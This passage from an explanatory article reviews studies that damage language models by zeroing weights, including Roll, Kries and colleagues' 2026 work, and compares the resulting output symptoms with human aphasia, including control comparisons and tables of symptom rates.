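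The random control shows that the choice of units matters, but not that the chosen units are related to aphasia. The units that contribute most to learning patients' speech may be important for conversation in general. A better control would damage the units that contribute most to learning transcripts of healthy speakers. If that lowered the score just as much, the original selection would not be specific to aphasia.

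The combined score also can't show which symptom appeared first, since poor naming and poor comprehension can produce the same total. In OLMo, damage to the Broca and Wernicke units soon lowered the score by similar amounts. In OLMoE, the Wernicke damage did more harm, and the gap grew towards 2%. That shows a difference in severity, but not necessarily in kind. The researchers used a classifier to check that their models sounded like the right type of patient, but they applied it to the copies trained on patients' speech, not to the damaged models.

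### A stricter comparison with patients

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) scored damaged models and people on the same list of symptoms. They tested five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They zeroed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one component of one layer at a time. They did this for seven components, four in the attention heads and three in the feed-forward layer. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each of the 112,426 responses for 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 speech samples from AphasiaBank, a collection of clinical recordings, with 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers.

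Every kind of symptom on the list appeared in the models, but in very different proportions than in people. Roll and colleagues also made a narrower comparison between AphasiaBank narratives and the models' answers to open-ended prompts. The table gives the average percentage of responses with each symptom in a category.

| Symptoms | AphasiaBank speakers | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
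| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Speech sounds | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases and going off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

On average, the damaged models barely differed from the intact ones, partly because the average includes light damage and damage to late layers, which had little effect. The small difference also means that the damage can't have caused most of the models' repetition and drifting off topic. The models always chose the most likely next token, which makes repetition more likely. Versions trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms than the base versions.

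Severity affected how much the symptoms changed, but the study gives no fixed order for their appearance. Damaging attention layers produced a slightly different mix of symptoms than damaging feed-forward layers. The overall difference was 3.7 percentage points, about as large as the change from one severity level to the next, and it grew to 8.1 points at 100% damage. Feed-forward damage led more often to unclear meaning and stock phrases.

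Larger models needed more damage before they showed symptoms. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, zeroing 25% of the gate weights, which control how active the feed-forward neurons are, made 41% of responses repetitive. The same damage to the attention keys, which help determine which tokens an attention head attends to, made only 2% repetitive.

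For the random control, one component was damaged throughout the first 13 layers of a Gemma model, then the same number of weights were zeroed at random. The intact model's responses averaged 27.4 words.

| Component and severity | Responses with a symptom, targeted | Responses with a symptom, random | Average words, targeted | Average words, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys, 75% | 70% | 80% | 18.2 | 25.9 |
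| Attention keys, 100% | 80% | 83% | 2.9 | 26.9 |
| Feed-forward gate, 75% | 100% | 88% | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| Feed-forward gate, 100% | 90% | 97% | 1.0 | 26.5 |

The model produced only punctuation when the gate was completely removed, but still wrote answers of normal length after random damage. Yet about the same share of responses showed a symptom under random and targeted damage. The symptom list was designed for people who can still speak, so it is a poor measure of a model that has collapsed.

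The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Problems with meaning and grammar were most common after damage to early layers, while problems with fluency and speech sounds peaked after damage about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Removing units from early layers first could therefore make meaning and grammar fail before fluency, while starting in the middle layers could reverse that order.

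The models' symptoms also rarely formed the combinations that define human aphasia. In a smaller set of texts scored by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model samples did. Roll and colleagues conclude that these types probably reflect how the human brain is organised, and that disrupting a system that processes language doesn't necessarily produce them.

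The closest resemblance, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, was between damage to the attention keys and anomic aphasia, in which people struggle to find words. It was also the only one that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the same damage had a similarity of 0.70 to the speech of healthy people, so most of the resemblance isn't specific to aphasia.
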